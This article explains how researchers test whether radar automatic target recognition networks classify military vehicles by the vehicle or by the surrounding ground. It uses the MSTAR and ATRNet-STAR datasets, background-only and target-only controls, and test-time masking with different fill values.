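# Testing whether military image recognizers look at the target or its surroundings

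## What does it mean for a recognizer to look at the surroundings?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a type, such as T-72 or BTR-70, to an object in an image from an ordinary camera, an infrared camera or a radar. Most of the public evidence on what such software relies on comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image of the ground by combining the echoes it receives along a flight path. SAR works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years the main benchmark has been MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US set of radar images of military vehicles. Neural networks now classify about 99 percent of vehicles correctly on its usual ten-type test.

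The 99 percent measures how often the network's answer matches the label, not which pixels led to the answer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) points out that networks learn whatever separates the classes in the training data, and the ground around a vehicle may do that as well as the vehicle does. A cue that separates the classes in the collected data but is not the object to be recognized is called a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in 2020 as shortcut learning. Its best-known illustration is a story, quite possibly a legend, about a tank detector that had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. There is stronger reason to suspect that networks use shortcuts on MSTAR, because *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) noted that some methods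 had classified MSTAR images well even with the targets hidden.

"Looking at the surroundings" is shorthand for at least four different claims about a network, and an experiment can support one of them without testing the others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a radar image contains and how researchers collected the images.

### What is in a radar chip

ATR software usually processes a radar scene in stages, which Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. A simple program searches the full image, which may cover a square kilometer or more, for spots that could hold a target. Later stages work on a small image, called a chip, around each spot. For MSTAR, a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, at roughly one foot per pixel, is large enough for the vehicle and its shadow, according to Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End ATR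 Leveraging Deep Learning*. Such a chip covers a square of ground about 39 meters on a side, and a vehicle 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide takes up less than 2 percent of it.

The radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. Two coordinates determine where each echo appears in the image: the reflecting point's position along the flight track and its slant range, the shortest distance from the track to that point (*SynSAR*, a radar simulator; Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each pixel sums all the echoes that share those coordinates, so the image is closer to a map of distances than to a view from above.

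A chip has three regions. The target region holds the vehicle's echoes, which are bright because metal plates and corners reflect much of the pulse straight back. The shadow is a dark area on the side of the vehicle away from the radar, where the pulses cannot reach. The clutter is everything else, meaning the grass, soil, bushes and wheel tracks around the vehicle. It looks grainy because each pixel adds up many small echoes that partly cancel.

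The shadow is often longer than the vehicle. Its length on flat ground is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. A vehicle 2.5 meters tall casts a shadow of 9.3 meters at 15 degrees and 8.2 meters at 17 degrees. The pixels inside the shadow are mostly noise, but its outline traces the vehicle's profile. Because the shadow lies on the ground but carries information about the vehicle, anyone removing the background has to decide whether to remove the shadow too.

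The border of the target region is a harder problem. A raised point is nearer to the radar than the ground beneath it, so its echo shifts toward the radar. In Song and colleagues' example, a roof 30 meters up appears about 43 meters from its footprint when the radar looks down steeply, at 35 degrees from the vertical. For a vehicle 2.5 meters tall, viewed at a depression angle of 15 degrees, the shift is only about 0.7 meters, or two MSTAR pixels.

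Then there are echoes that bounce more than once. The image-forming process places an echo by its travel time, so an echo that takes a detour ends up at half the length of its whole path, wherever that happens to be. Take a gun barrel two meters above flat ground, parallel to the flight track, at 15 degrees depression:

- The direct echo appears 0.54 meters in front of the spot beneath the barrel.
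- An echo that strikes the ground and then the barrel appears at the spot itself.
- An echo that goes from ground to barrel and back to the ground appears 0.54 meters behind it.

One barrel can therefore appear as three lines, nearly two pixels apart. The two detoured echoes reflect off a patch of ground about 7.5 meters closer to the radar, and their lines change in brightness if that patch is rough or wet. Strong echoes also spill into neighboring pixels, and an echo that bounces around inside a cavity arrives late and leaves a streak pointing away from the radar.

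Some of the vehicle's signal therefore lies outside its outline, and some of the signal inside it depends on the ground. Erasing the vehicle exactly along its outline leaves traces of it in the background. Erasing a wide margin around it as well removes those traces, but also removes some of the ground.

### How a vehicle type comes to have its own ground

The US military collected the public MSTAR images in two campaigns, using the same airborne sensor from Sandia National Laboratories. Wise and colleagues place the first near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and the second at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The usual benchmark has ten vehicle types, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train networks on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. They call this split the standard operating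 condition (SOC), in which training and test images come from nearly the same conditions. Shaya's version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images.

The two halves differ by only two degrees and almost nothing else. According to Masarik and colleagues, they show the same vehicles on the same patches of ground, imaged on successive flight passes with the same sensor and the same image processing. The inventory published by Wise and colleagues shows that eight of the ten vehicle types are represented by a single physical vehicle, so every image labeled "T-62", for example, shows the same tank. Only the BMP-2 and the T-72 are represented by several vehicles.

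The aircraft images a vehicle from all sides as it stands in a field, then returns to image it in the same spot at a slightly lower angle. Every training and test chip labeled T-62 therefore shows the ground around the same tank. A recognizer can identify the type from a bush, a rut or the average brightness of the grass as dependably as from the turret. The ground turns in the image as the aircraft moves around the vehicle, but this does little to prevent the problem. For most types the set holds about 300 chips at 17 degrees, or one view every 1.2 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so nearly every test chip closely resembles a training chip.

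Wise and colleagues, who designed AdaptSAPS, an early problem set that used MSTAR, told users not to exploit what they knew about the collections by reading the site, time or coordinates from the file headers. They also assumed that it made no significant difference which of the two collections a chip came from. But if the ground looks different from one site to another, a network can identify the site from the pixels without the header.

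It is harder to establish which features of the ground reveal the target's type. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the link are not public. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, write that MSTAR covers three grasslands but that most of the public images come from one location, which is hard to reconcile with two campaigns in two states. Even so, Liu and colleagues find that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on the dataset, and an article for the US defense community, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, attributes its continued use mostly to the cost of flying a radar.

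Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace it, and they name the "pseudo-correlation between target and background" among MSTAR's faults.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1995 and 1996, United States | 2023 to 2024, China |
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Ground | Grassland | City, factory, sandstone, woodland, bare soil |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
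| Depression angles | 15°, 17°, 30°, 45° | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |
| Vehicle's place in the chip | Center | Random offset |
| Standard split | Train at 17°, test at 15° | Random 70/30 |

The published size is 194,324 images, though Shaya found that this counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems, and worked with 97,375.

Using five kinds of ground makes it less likely that a vehicle type has a ground to itself, but a network could still use the surroundings as a clue. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil, so a network that recognizes trees can rule out the other 29. Liu and colleagues also say that they did not move the vehicles often because of time and cost. The random split adds to the problem because the radar recorded each view in four polarizations (combinations of the orientation of the outgoing and returning waves), and each became a separate chip.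 If a random draw sends 70 percent of all chips to training, there is about a 97 percent chance that the training set contains at least one of the other three chips from a given test chip's view, which show the same vehicle on the same ground at the same moment.

ATRNet-STAR also has a second, much harder split, in which networks train on sandstone and bare soil, and the city, factory and woodland appear only in the test. Accuracy is far lower on this split, but that alone doesn't show that the ground is the cause, and the four claims begin to differ on that question.

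### Four claims

- The background contains information about the class. This is a claim about a set of images. It holds if somebody could guess the type from the ground better than by chance, and it would hold if nobody had ever trained a network.
- This trained network uses the background. Here the claim is about one network: its output changes when the ground changes and the vehicle stays the same.
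- The network needs the background for a correct answer. That is a claim about a network and particular images. Without the ground, an answer that was right becomes wrong.
- Using the background causes errors elsewhere. This one involves a network and a new place, where the old link between ground and type no longer holds and the network goes wrong because of it.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose there are two vehicle types. Type A is 7 meters long and stands on wet ground in every image, and type B is 5 meters long and always stands on dry ground. A recognizer computes the score

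s = (L − 6) + w × g

where L is the length it measures in meters and g is +1 for wet ground, −1 for dry ground and 0 if the ground is hidden. It answers "A" if s is above zero and "B" if s is below. The weight w comes out of training. For a vehicle of type A the scores are:

| Weight w | On its usual wet ground | Ground hidden | On dry ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
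| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 (wrong) |

With w = 0, the recognizer does not use the background, even though wet or dry ground identifies the type every time. With w = 0.5, it uses the ground but does not need it, and moving the vehicle to dry ground causes no errors. With w = 2, it still does not need the ground, because its answer stays right when the ground is hidden, but it fails when the ground indicates the wrong type. The recognizer needs the ground when the vehicle itself provides too little information. For example, if a net covers both ends of the vehicle and the measured length is 6 meters, only the ground can tip the score toward one type.

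All three versions classify every image in the original data correctly, so we can't distinguish them by their accuracy on it. Using the ground also isn't always a fault. If type A really did always stand on wet ground, the recognizer with w = 2 would do no harm and would handle noisy length measurements better.

### Which test bears on which claim

A background-only control, also called a clutter-only control, trains and tests a network on images with the target removed. If this network scores above chance and no trace of the vehicle remains in the pixels, the background contains information about the class. The result cannot show whether the original network, which scored 99 percent, uses that information, because the control trains a different network. A target-only control, which trains and tests a network on images with everything outside the target area removed, has the same limit. It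 shows whether the vehicle alone is enough for a high score, but a network trained on whole chips may still rely on the background.

To show that a network uses the surroundings, we have to examine the trained network itself. Test-time masking hides part of the image from a network that trained on whole images. If the answer changes, the hidden part mattered. If a right answer turns wrong, the network may have needed that part, but the value that replaces the hidden pixels can also cause the error. In the invented example, the recognizer with w = 2 might treat black pixels as dry ground and fail as if it needed the ground. A related method hides target, shadow and clutter in every combination and divides the score among them to measure how much the network uses each one.

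Attribution maps, commonly saliency maps or Grad-CAM, are also meant to show which parts of an image a recognizer uses. They score each pixel or region by its supposed importance to one output. Because they don't involve changing the scene, their results are only a hint and still need checking.

A background swap tests directly for use by placing the same target on a different background and recording whether the answer changes. It is also evidence about harm, but only to the extent that the composite image resembles one that a radar could have taken. That resemblance can be imperfect because, as the gun barrel shows, a vehicle cut from one field keeps echoes that bounced off that field.

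The most direct evidence that relying on the background does harm comes from a held-out site, a place that supplied test images but no training images. A drop in accuracy there could have other causes, because a new site may also have trees that hide part of the vehicle or walls that add echoes. One way to separate these causes is to train one network on whole chips and another on the target area alone, then test both on images from the new site. If the target-only network makes fewer errors there but had no advantage at the old site, the background is the likely source of the difference.

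## Can the vehicle type be guessed after the vehicle is removed?

The vehicle type can be guessed after the vehicle is removed from MSTAR images, and radar researchers have known this for about two decades. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by exploiting the clutter that MSTAR's training and test images share. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

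The 2004 study, *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, compared MSTAR with a dataset from QinetiQ, a British defense company. The QinetiQ dataset has 4,006 images of nine vehicle types. Liu and colleagues describe it as less idealized than MSTAR because the vehicles are off center and in stronger clutter.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target* that researchers who later turned to neural networks paid the problem little attention. Many of them used only the center of each chip, which removes much of the clutter but not all of it, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*. Zhou's team also trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, without the target or shadow, and Peng and colleagues report that it still got more than 40 percent right.

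### Running the control

The idea is simple, but a careless version can let the vehicle back in. Shaya proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Choose a square big enough to cover the vehicle, and use the same size for every chip.
2. Center the square on the vehicle in every training and test chip, and set the pixels inside it to zero.
3. Adjust the contrast of each chip using only the pixels that are still visible.
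4. Train a new network on the masked training chips, with their original labels.
5. Test it on the masked test chips, and compare its score with what a guesser could get without looking at the image.

The target-only control is the same procedure with the mask reversed, so that the square stays and everything outside it becomes zero.

The masked square has to be the same size in every image because the hole is part of the network's input. A mask cut along the vehicle's outline would leave a hole in the shape of the vehicle. Even a rectangle fitted to each vehicle would reveal its length and width, which the network could use to distinguish a truck from a car.

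A network trained only on unmasked chips may fail on masked ones simply because the black square is unfamiliar. This is the main difficulty with hiding parts of an image from a trained network. The control also avoids this problem by putting the same black square in every training chip as well as every test chip.

The contrast step is easier to get wrong. Radar brightness varies enormously, so researchers usually stretch each chip between a dark level and a bright level before training. Shaya uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the pixel values. In a whole MSTAR chip of 16,384 pixels, the brightest 1 percent is 164 pixels, and most of them will be on the vehicle. Suppose two chips show identical grass with a brightness of 20. The 99th percentile is 200 in the chip with a dull vehicle and 400 in the chip with a bright one. If the stretch sets the 99th percentile to 1 and leaves zero at zero,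 the grass comes out at 0.10 in the first chip and 0.05 in the second. Blanking out the vehicles afterwards doesn't undo this, so the network could still sort them by the gray level of the grass. Computing the percentiles from only the pixels left visible prevents this.

Image files can carry the same trace from an earlier step. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the official tool for converting MSTAR data to JPEG maps the brightness to a range of 0 to 255 and enhances the contrast. If the vehicle's echoes set the top of that range, the vehicle has already darkened or brightened the ground in the JPEG. Shaya worked from the logarithm of the radar magnitudes instead. The ATRNet-STAR images that he used are 8-bit files, for which Liu and colleagues compressed the radar magnitudes nonlinearly into 256 levels.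 They describe doing this while producing the large ground images, before cutting out the chips, so a single vehicle probably had little influence on the scale.

In ATRNet-STAR, the vehicles sit at random offsets from the center, and the black square moves with them. If the offsets differ between types, for example because a long vehicle has to stay near the middle to fit into the chip, the square's position is a clue to the vehicle type. To check for this, Shaya trained an additional network, the mask-position control, only on black-and-white maps of which pixels were visible. This control would be pointless on MSTAR, where the square is in the same place in every chip.

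### MSTAR with the vehicle blanked out

Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and averaged each result over three training runs. The network scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR chips. Shaya then covered the center of each chip with a 96-pixel square, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge. A network trained on these frames still classified 73.3 percent of the vehicles correctly.

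Shaya compares this with 10 percent, the expected score from picking among the ten types at random. That baseline is too low because the test set is uneven: 587 of its 3,203 chips show a BMP-2, so a recognizer that ignored the image and always answered "BMP-2" would score 18 percent. The score from the frame of ground is therefore about four times what a recognizer could get without using the image, not seven. The finding easily holds against this higher baseline, but a control that scored 17 percent would beat random guessing without being evidence that the ground reveals the vehicle type.

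Shaya also trained a small network from scratch, to check that the effect didn't depend on a large pretrained one. It scored 80.6 percent on whole chips. With the vehicle blanked out, the two networks scored as follows:

| Side of the square (pixels) | Share of the chip still visible | Small network | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 86% | 75.6% | |
| 64 | 75% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| 80 | 61% | 64.0% | |
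| 96 | 44% | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| 112 | 23% | 39.9% | |

The small network's accuracy was only five points lower with the central 48 pixels blanked out than on whole chips. Even in the last row, where the visible frame is 8 pixels wide, accuracy is more than double the 18 percent baseline.

ConvNeXt lost less than two points when the square grew from 64 to 96 pixels. If traces of the vehicle just outside the smaller square were responsible for the scores, the larger square should have removed most of them and the scores should have collapsed. Shaya concludes that the information is spread through the clutter and is not confined to the ground beside the vehicle.

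Some of the vehicle's shadow may have survived. The shadow of a vehicle 2.5 meters tall, at a depression angle of 15 degrees, ends between 9 and 13 meters from the center of the chip, depending on where the highest part of the vehicle is. If each pixel covers a foot, a 96-pixel square reaches 14.6 meters from the center and hides the whole shadow, while a 64-pixel square reaches 9.8 meters and may not. But radar images often have pixels somewhat smaller than the resolution. At 0.2 meters per pixel, even the 96-pixel square would reach only 9.6 meters. A visible tip could help a network identify the vehicle. Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 study Shaya summarizes, reported 77.0 percent accuracy from the shadow alone. Late echoes from inside the vehicle can also leave a streak that crosses the edge of the square.

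It is harder to say what the networks pick up in the frame. Average brightness can't be the main cue, because the contrast step brings every frame to roughly the same range. Texture is one candidate. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the plants affect how the ground scatters radar waves. The other candidate is layout, the particular bushes and ruts around each vehicle. Cutting the frame into small tiles and shuffling them would help separate the two, because this destroys the layout but keeps most of the texture.

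Using only clutter, Zhou's network scored a little over 40 percent, while ConvNeXt scored 74.9 percent with a 64-pixel square. A background-only score is therefore a lower limit on how much can be extracted from the background, since another method might extract more. A low score is weak evidence that the background is uninformative.

### ATRNet-STAR, where the ground varies

One might expect five kinds of ground to break the link between type and background. On the standard random split, Shaya found that they do not. ConvNeXt scored 90.8 percent on whole chips and 63.3 percent with an 80-pixel square over the vehicle, where random guessing among 40 types gives 2.5 percent. (The 90.8 percent is lower than the 96.0 percent that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt, because Shaya capped the training data at 800 chips per type.)

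The mask-position control scored 5.2 percent, about twice the score expected from guessing. The vehicle's placement reveals a little about its type, but far too little to explain the 63.3 percent score.

Nor can the network have got there by recognizing the kind of ground. Identifying the woodland or the bare soil would narrow its guess to 11 types, but these two scenes supply only 8.5 percent of the images. If the types within each scene are equally common, a recognizer that always knew the scene and nothing else would be right about 3 percent of the time:

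0.915 × 1/40 + 0.085 × 1/11 ≈ 0.031

To reach 63.3 percent, a network needs much finer information, such as which corner of the factory yard it is looking at. The random split makes this kind of information easy to use, because nearly every test chip has a twin in the full training set: the same view in one of the other three polarizations. Shaya's cap makes twins rarer. He trained on 28,800 of the 97,375 chips, or about 30 percent, so if the cap selected chips at random, the chance of at least one twin is

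1 − 0.70³ ≈ 0.66

So for about two-thirds of the test chips, the training data included the same patch of ground at the same moment, with the correct label. Shaya chose not to re-split any data at random, because neighboring views of a vehicle are near-duplicates and would end up in both the training and test sets. But the official split, which he used as distributed, is already random and has the same problem.

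The 63.3 percent background-only accuracy is still valid. The control is meant to measure how much the backgrounds in this split reveal about vehicle type, and a network trained on whole chips can use the same clues. But the figure applies only to this split and doesn't measure how much city streets or factory yards reveal about vehicles in general. When the test scenes were absent from training, background-only accuracy fell to 6.9 percent.

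The shadow is a bigger worry here than on MSTAR because each pixel covers less ground. At 0.12 to 0.15 meters per pixel, an 80-pixel square reaches only 4.8 to 6 meters from the center of the vehicle. A truck 3 meters tall casts a shadow of 11.2 meters at a depression angle of 15 degrees, 5.2 meters at 30 degrees and 1.7 meters at 60 degrees. In the 15-degree chips, which make up 23 percent of the test set, much of that shadow lies outside the square, and its length depends on the truck's height. Any vehicle longer than 9.6 to 12 meters would also extend beyond the square.

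Breaking down the background-only score by depression angle would be an easy way to check whether shadows contribute much. If they do, the score should be highest at 15 degrees. The score drops to 6.9 percent at new scenes, which suggests that shadows are not the main source, since a shadow keeps its length when the truck moves. This evidence is not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues note that shadows are less distinct in the cluttered scenes used for that test.

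### How much of the "target-only" image is target?

Shaya also ran the reverse control, leaving only the central square visible. ConvNeXt scored 98.5 percent on MSTAR and 87.3 percent on ATRNet-STAR. He concludes that the vehicle alone is enough for a high score on both datasets, but the square in ATRNet-STAR images contains a lot besides the vehicle, so the conclusion doesn't follow for at least that dataset.

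The median bounding box in ATRNet-STAR is 45 by 45 pixels, and the square is 80 by 80. The box therefore fills

45² / 80² = 2,025 / 6,400 ≈ 32 percent

of the square, and the other two-thirds is surroundings. The box contains some ground too. A car 5 meters long and 2 meters wide, standing at 45 degrees to the edges of the chip, fills only about 41 percent of its box. On MSTAR, a vehicle 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide fills between 6 and 15 percent of the 64-pixel square, depending on whether a pixel covers 0.3 or 0.2 meters. The rest is shadow and grass.

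Results with tighter masks support Shaya's conclusion on MSTAR. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2 percent for the target alone, using masks that followed its outline. Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on cut-out targets. It scored 97.3 percent with outlines from SARbake, a public set of masks for MSTAR, and 95.2 percent with outlines from an automatic segmentation method.

The lower figure is fairer. SARbake's outlines come from 3D models of the vehicles, so drawing the mask requires already knowing the vehicle type. Peng and colleagues object that a user in the field would not have such a mask until the recognition was finished. An outline drawn from the image alone avoids this problem. It does reveal the vehicle's size and shape, but that is acceptable in a target-only control because size and shape belong to the target.

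ATRNet-STAR provides bounding boxes for its vehicles but not outlines. Cropping to the box would still be a stricter control than the 80-pixel square, though it would also cut off part of the shadow. Until someone does this, 87.3 percent is best read as the score for a vehicle shown with a good deal of its surroundings.

### From the control back to the original network

Even with perfect masks, the background-only score would measure how well a network can guess the vehicle type when it is trained on the background alone. A network trained on whole chips can learn from the vehicle, the background or both, so the score would not show how much that network relies on the background.

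These scores are weak evidence of whether a network trained on whole chips uses the vehicle or the ground. On MSTAR with a 64-pixel square, the ground outside the square was enough to identify the vehicle in 74.9 percent of the test chips, and the square alone was enough in 98.5 percent. Because these add up to 173.4 percent, either one must have been enough in at least 73.4 percent of the chips. The same calculation for ATRNet-STAR gives at least 50.6 percent. When a network trained on whole chips gets one of these right, it may have used the vehicle, the ground or both. In the invented example of wet and dry ground, a background-only recognizer would score 100 percent even if the recognizer trained on whole images gave the ground a weight of zero.

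For the same reason, a background-only score of 73.3 percent does not mean that the ground accounts for 73.3 of the 99.1 points and the vehicle for the other 25.8.

This matters most for Shaya's result on radar pretraining. ConvNeXt learned its basic features from photographs, and a network pretrained on radar images might attend more to the vehicle. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built such a network, of the same name, by taking one pretrained on photographs and training it further on 186,600 unlabeled radar images from 14 public datasets. The network learned to predict the edges in hidden patches of an image from the visible parts. The team combined many datasets partly to dilute MSTAR's background problem.

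Shaya gave SARATR-X the same controls:

| Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only (96-pixel square) | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, background only (80-pixel square) | 67.5% | 63.3% |

The two networks are nearly equal on whole chips, but SARATR-X is 4 to 6 points better in every training run when the vehicle is removed. Part of the difference on MSTAR may arise because SARATR-X was pretrained on all the MSTAR images, which included training it to predict patches of the same ground that appears in the test. ATRNet-STAR was not among the 14 pretraining datasets, and SARATR-X still leads by 4.2 points there, so prior exposure to the test images cannot fully explain its advantage.

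Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that predicting hidden patches teaches a network to represent terrain well. This is plausible because most patches of a radar image are terrain. But the two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining images, and Shaya enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels only for SARATR-X. Running the SARATR-X architecture with only its photographic pretraining would show what the radar images added.

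Shaya goes further and writes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. But the control shows only that SARATR-X guesses the vehicle type more accurately from the background alone. A network that can do this might not use the background when the vehicle is in view.

Language researchers have had the same argument. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone did better than chance on the standard datasets. Many readers took this as a sign that models trained on both sentences weren't using the premise either.

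Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They collected examples that a hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, edited each premise so that a different label became correct, and gave the edited examples to a model trained on both sentences. That model had learned to use the premise, even where the hypothesis strongly suggested the original label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on whole inputs sometimes do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

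No one could have predicted either outcome from the hypothesis-only scores. The radar equivalent of editing the premise is to change the ground or the vehicle in the image and record the original network's output.

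## What happens when parts of the image are hidden from a trained recognizer?

The simplest way to change an image is to cover part of it. In test-time masking, researchers overwrite one region of each test chip and run the original network on the result without retraining it.

A network needs a full grid of numbers as input, so hidden pixels must be replaced with other values. The replacement is called the fill value, or the baseline in the attribution literature. Much of the difficulty with masking comes from choosing the fill value.

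### Hiding the target, the shadow and the clutter

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, ran this test on MSTAR. They started with AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow network pretrained on photographs, and trained it further on MSTAR chips, shifting the vehicles at random in each round. It scored 98 percent on whole test chips. They then divided each test chip into target, shadow and clutter using the SARbake outlines, set each region and each pair of regions to zero in turn, and ran the same network on the results.

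The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all ten types together and for six of them:

| Visible regions | All types | T-72 | BTR-70 | BRDM-2 | D7 | ZIL | ZSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 98 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Shadow and clutter | 27 | 0 | 29 | 88 | 0 | 97 | 4 |
| Target and clutter | 65 | 94 | 98 | 13 | 15 | 74 | 72 |
| Target and shadow | 33 | 17 | 5 | 9 | 87 | 34 | 99 |
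| Target only | 34 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 88 | 36 | 99 |
| Shadow only | 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 80 | 48 | 4 |
| Clutter only | 23 | 0 | 70 | 37 | 0 | 97 | 4 |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy by 65 points, almost as much as the 71 points lost by hiding the target. Taken at face value, this means the network relies on the grass nearly as much as on the vehicle. The clearest example is the BTR-70, a troop carrier, which the network identified correctly 70 percent of the time from the clutter alone. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to the known link between ground and vehicle type in MSTAR, but they also note that the clutter region contains echoes that bounced between the vehicle and the ground. In contrast, the network identified the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, correctly 99 percent of the time from the target alone and 4 percent of the time from the clutter alone.

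The network correctly identifies the ZIL, a truck, 97 percent of the time from clutter alone. The ground around it may be very distinctive, but Belloni and colleagues warn that the network may choose "ZIL" when it is uncertain. A network that answered "ZIL" for every odd-looking chip would get all the ZILs right and everything else wrong. The clutter-only scores look much like that, with no type above 9 percent except the ZIL, the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2. The average for the nine types other than the ZIL is 14 percent.

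Checking whether "ZIL" is the network's usual answer to clutter requires counting how many clutter-only chips of other vehicles it labels "ZIL". The published table doesn't include that count, only the share of right answers. The ZSU's 99 percent is open to the same doubt, since "ZSU" could be the network's usual answer to a bright shape on black.

A stronger sign that the black pixels themselves affect the answers is that accuracy for several types rises when more of the chip is blacked out. The D7, a bulldozer, scores 15 percent with the target and clutter visible, and 88 percent when the clutter is also blacked out. The BTR-70 rises from 29 percent with the target blacked out to 70 percent when its shadow is blacked out too. Blacking out pixels can't add information about the vehicle, so lost information alone can't explain these results.

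### How a network can fail on a black background

The target-only score of 34 percent is puzzling, because Shaya's network, trained on targets alone, reached 98.5 percent. The networks and masks differ, but those differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

The fall from 98 to 34 percent may be partly because the network relies on the ground, but it also reflects how unusual a target-only chip is. Clutter covers roughly nine-tenths of a 128-pixel chip, so setting it to zero leaves a small bright shape in a black square, and the training set contained nothing like that.

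The invented recognizer from the first section, which scores a vehicle as (L − 6) + w × g, shows how strangeness alone can produce such a result. Take w = 0.5, the version that uses the ground but does not need it. Suppose it computes g from the brightness of the ground, with +1 for wet ground and −1 for dry, and that pure black, far darker than any dry field, comes out at −3. With the ground blacked out:

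- Type A, 7 meters long, scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "B", which is wrong.
- Type B, 5 meters long, scores −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the answer is "B", which is right.

Accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent when the ground is blacked out. The recognizer fails to identify type A only on black ground. It correctly identifies type A on real dry ground, with a score of 0.5, even though the blackout result suggests that recognizing type A depends entirely on the ground and recognizing type B does not depend on it at all.

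Networks for photographs behave similarly. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares of photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a standard network. With half of each image hidden, its answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles. The answers also changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" after they masked other parts of the scan, although the tumor was still visible.

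Both teams measure the pile-up by comparing how often each answer occurs before and after masking:

D = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of whole images that get answer k, and qₖ is the share of masked images that do. D is zero if the shares stay the same. In the invented example, the answers go from half "A" and half "B" to all "B", so D = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a network gave ten answers equally often on whole images but always answered "ZIL" on masked ones, D would be ln 10 ≈ 2.3. D can be low even when masking causes errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

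### What to put in the hole

Zero is an especially poor fill value for radar images because a blacked-out vehicle looks like an extension of its own shadow, whereas in a photograph black is one color among many. The SARbake mask also follows the vehicle's outline, so the silhouette remains visible.

Setting hidden pixels to zero also makes the comparison between regions unfair, because the shadow is already dark and hiding it changes the chip much less than hiding the target or the clutter. Belloni and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why accuracy was highest with only the shadow hidden, which weakens their conclusion that the network uses the shadow least. Still, it is odd that darkening already dark pixels lowered accuracy by 33 points. One possible reason is that some SARbake regions don't match the actual image, as Li and colleagues point out, so the "shadow" mask may have blacked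 out some grass or part of the vehicle.

The problem also occurs in photographs, in a milder form. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a study of fills, includes white as well as black because black hardly changes an object that is already nearly black. White would not solve the problem in radar images, where it would look like a large metal reflector.

The usual alternatives have these effects on a radar chip:

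| Fill | A hidden vehicle becomes | Hidden ground becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | More shadow | Shadow on every side |
| Mean brightness | A smooth patch | A smooth plain |
| Blur | A bright smear in the same place | Ground of the same brightness, without detail |
| Random noise | Grain of the wrong kind | Grain of the wrong kind |
| Clutter from the same chip | Nearly natural ground | Much the same ground |
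| Clutter from another chip | Ground that may not match | Another vehicle's ground |
| Inpainting | Whatever the model expects there | Invented ground |

Li and colleagues filled the hidden parts with weak random noise instead of zeros, because zeros look like dark shadow. They found that neither fill was neutral, since a chip made entirely of either one still got a nonzero score for at least one vehicle type. Running the network on such a chip is a quick way to see which vehicle types the fill favors.

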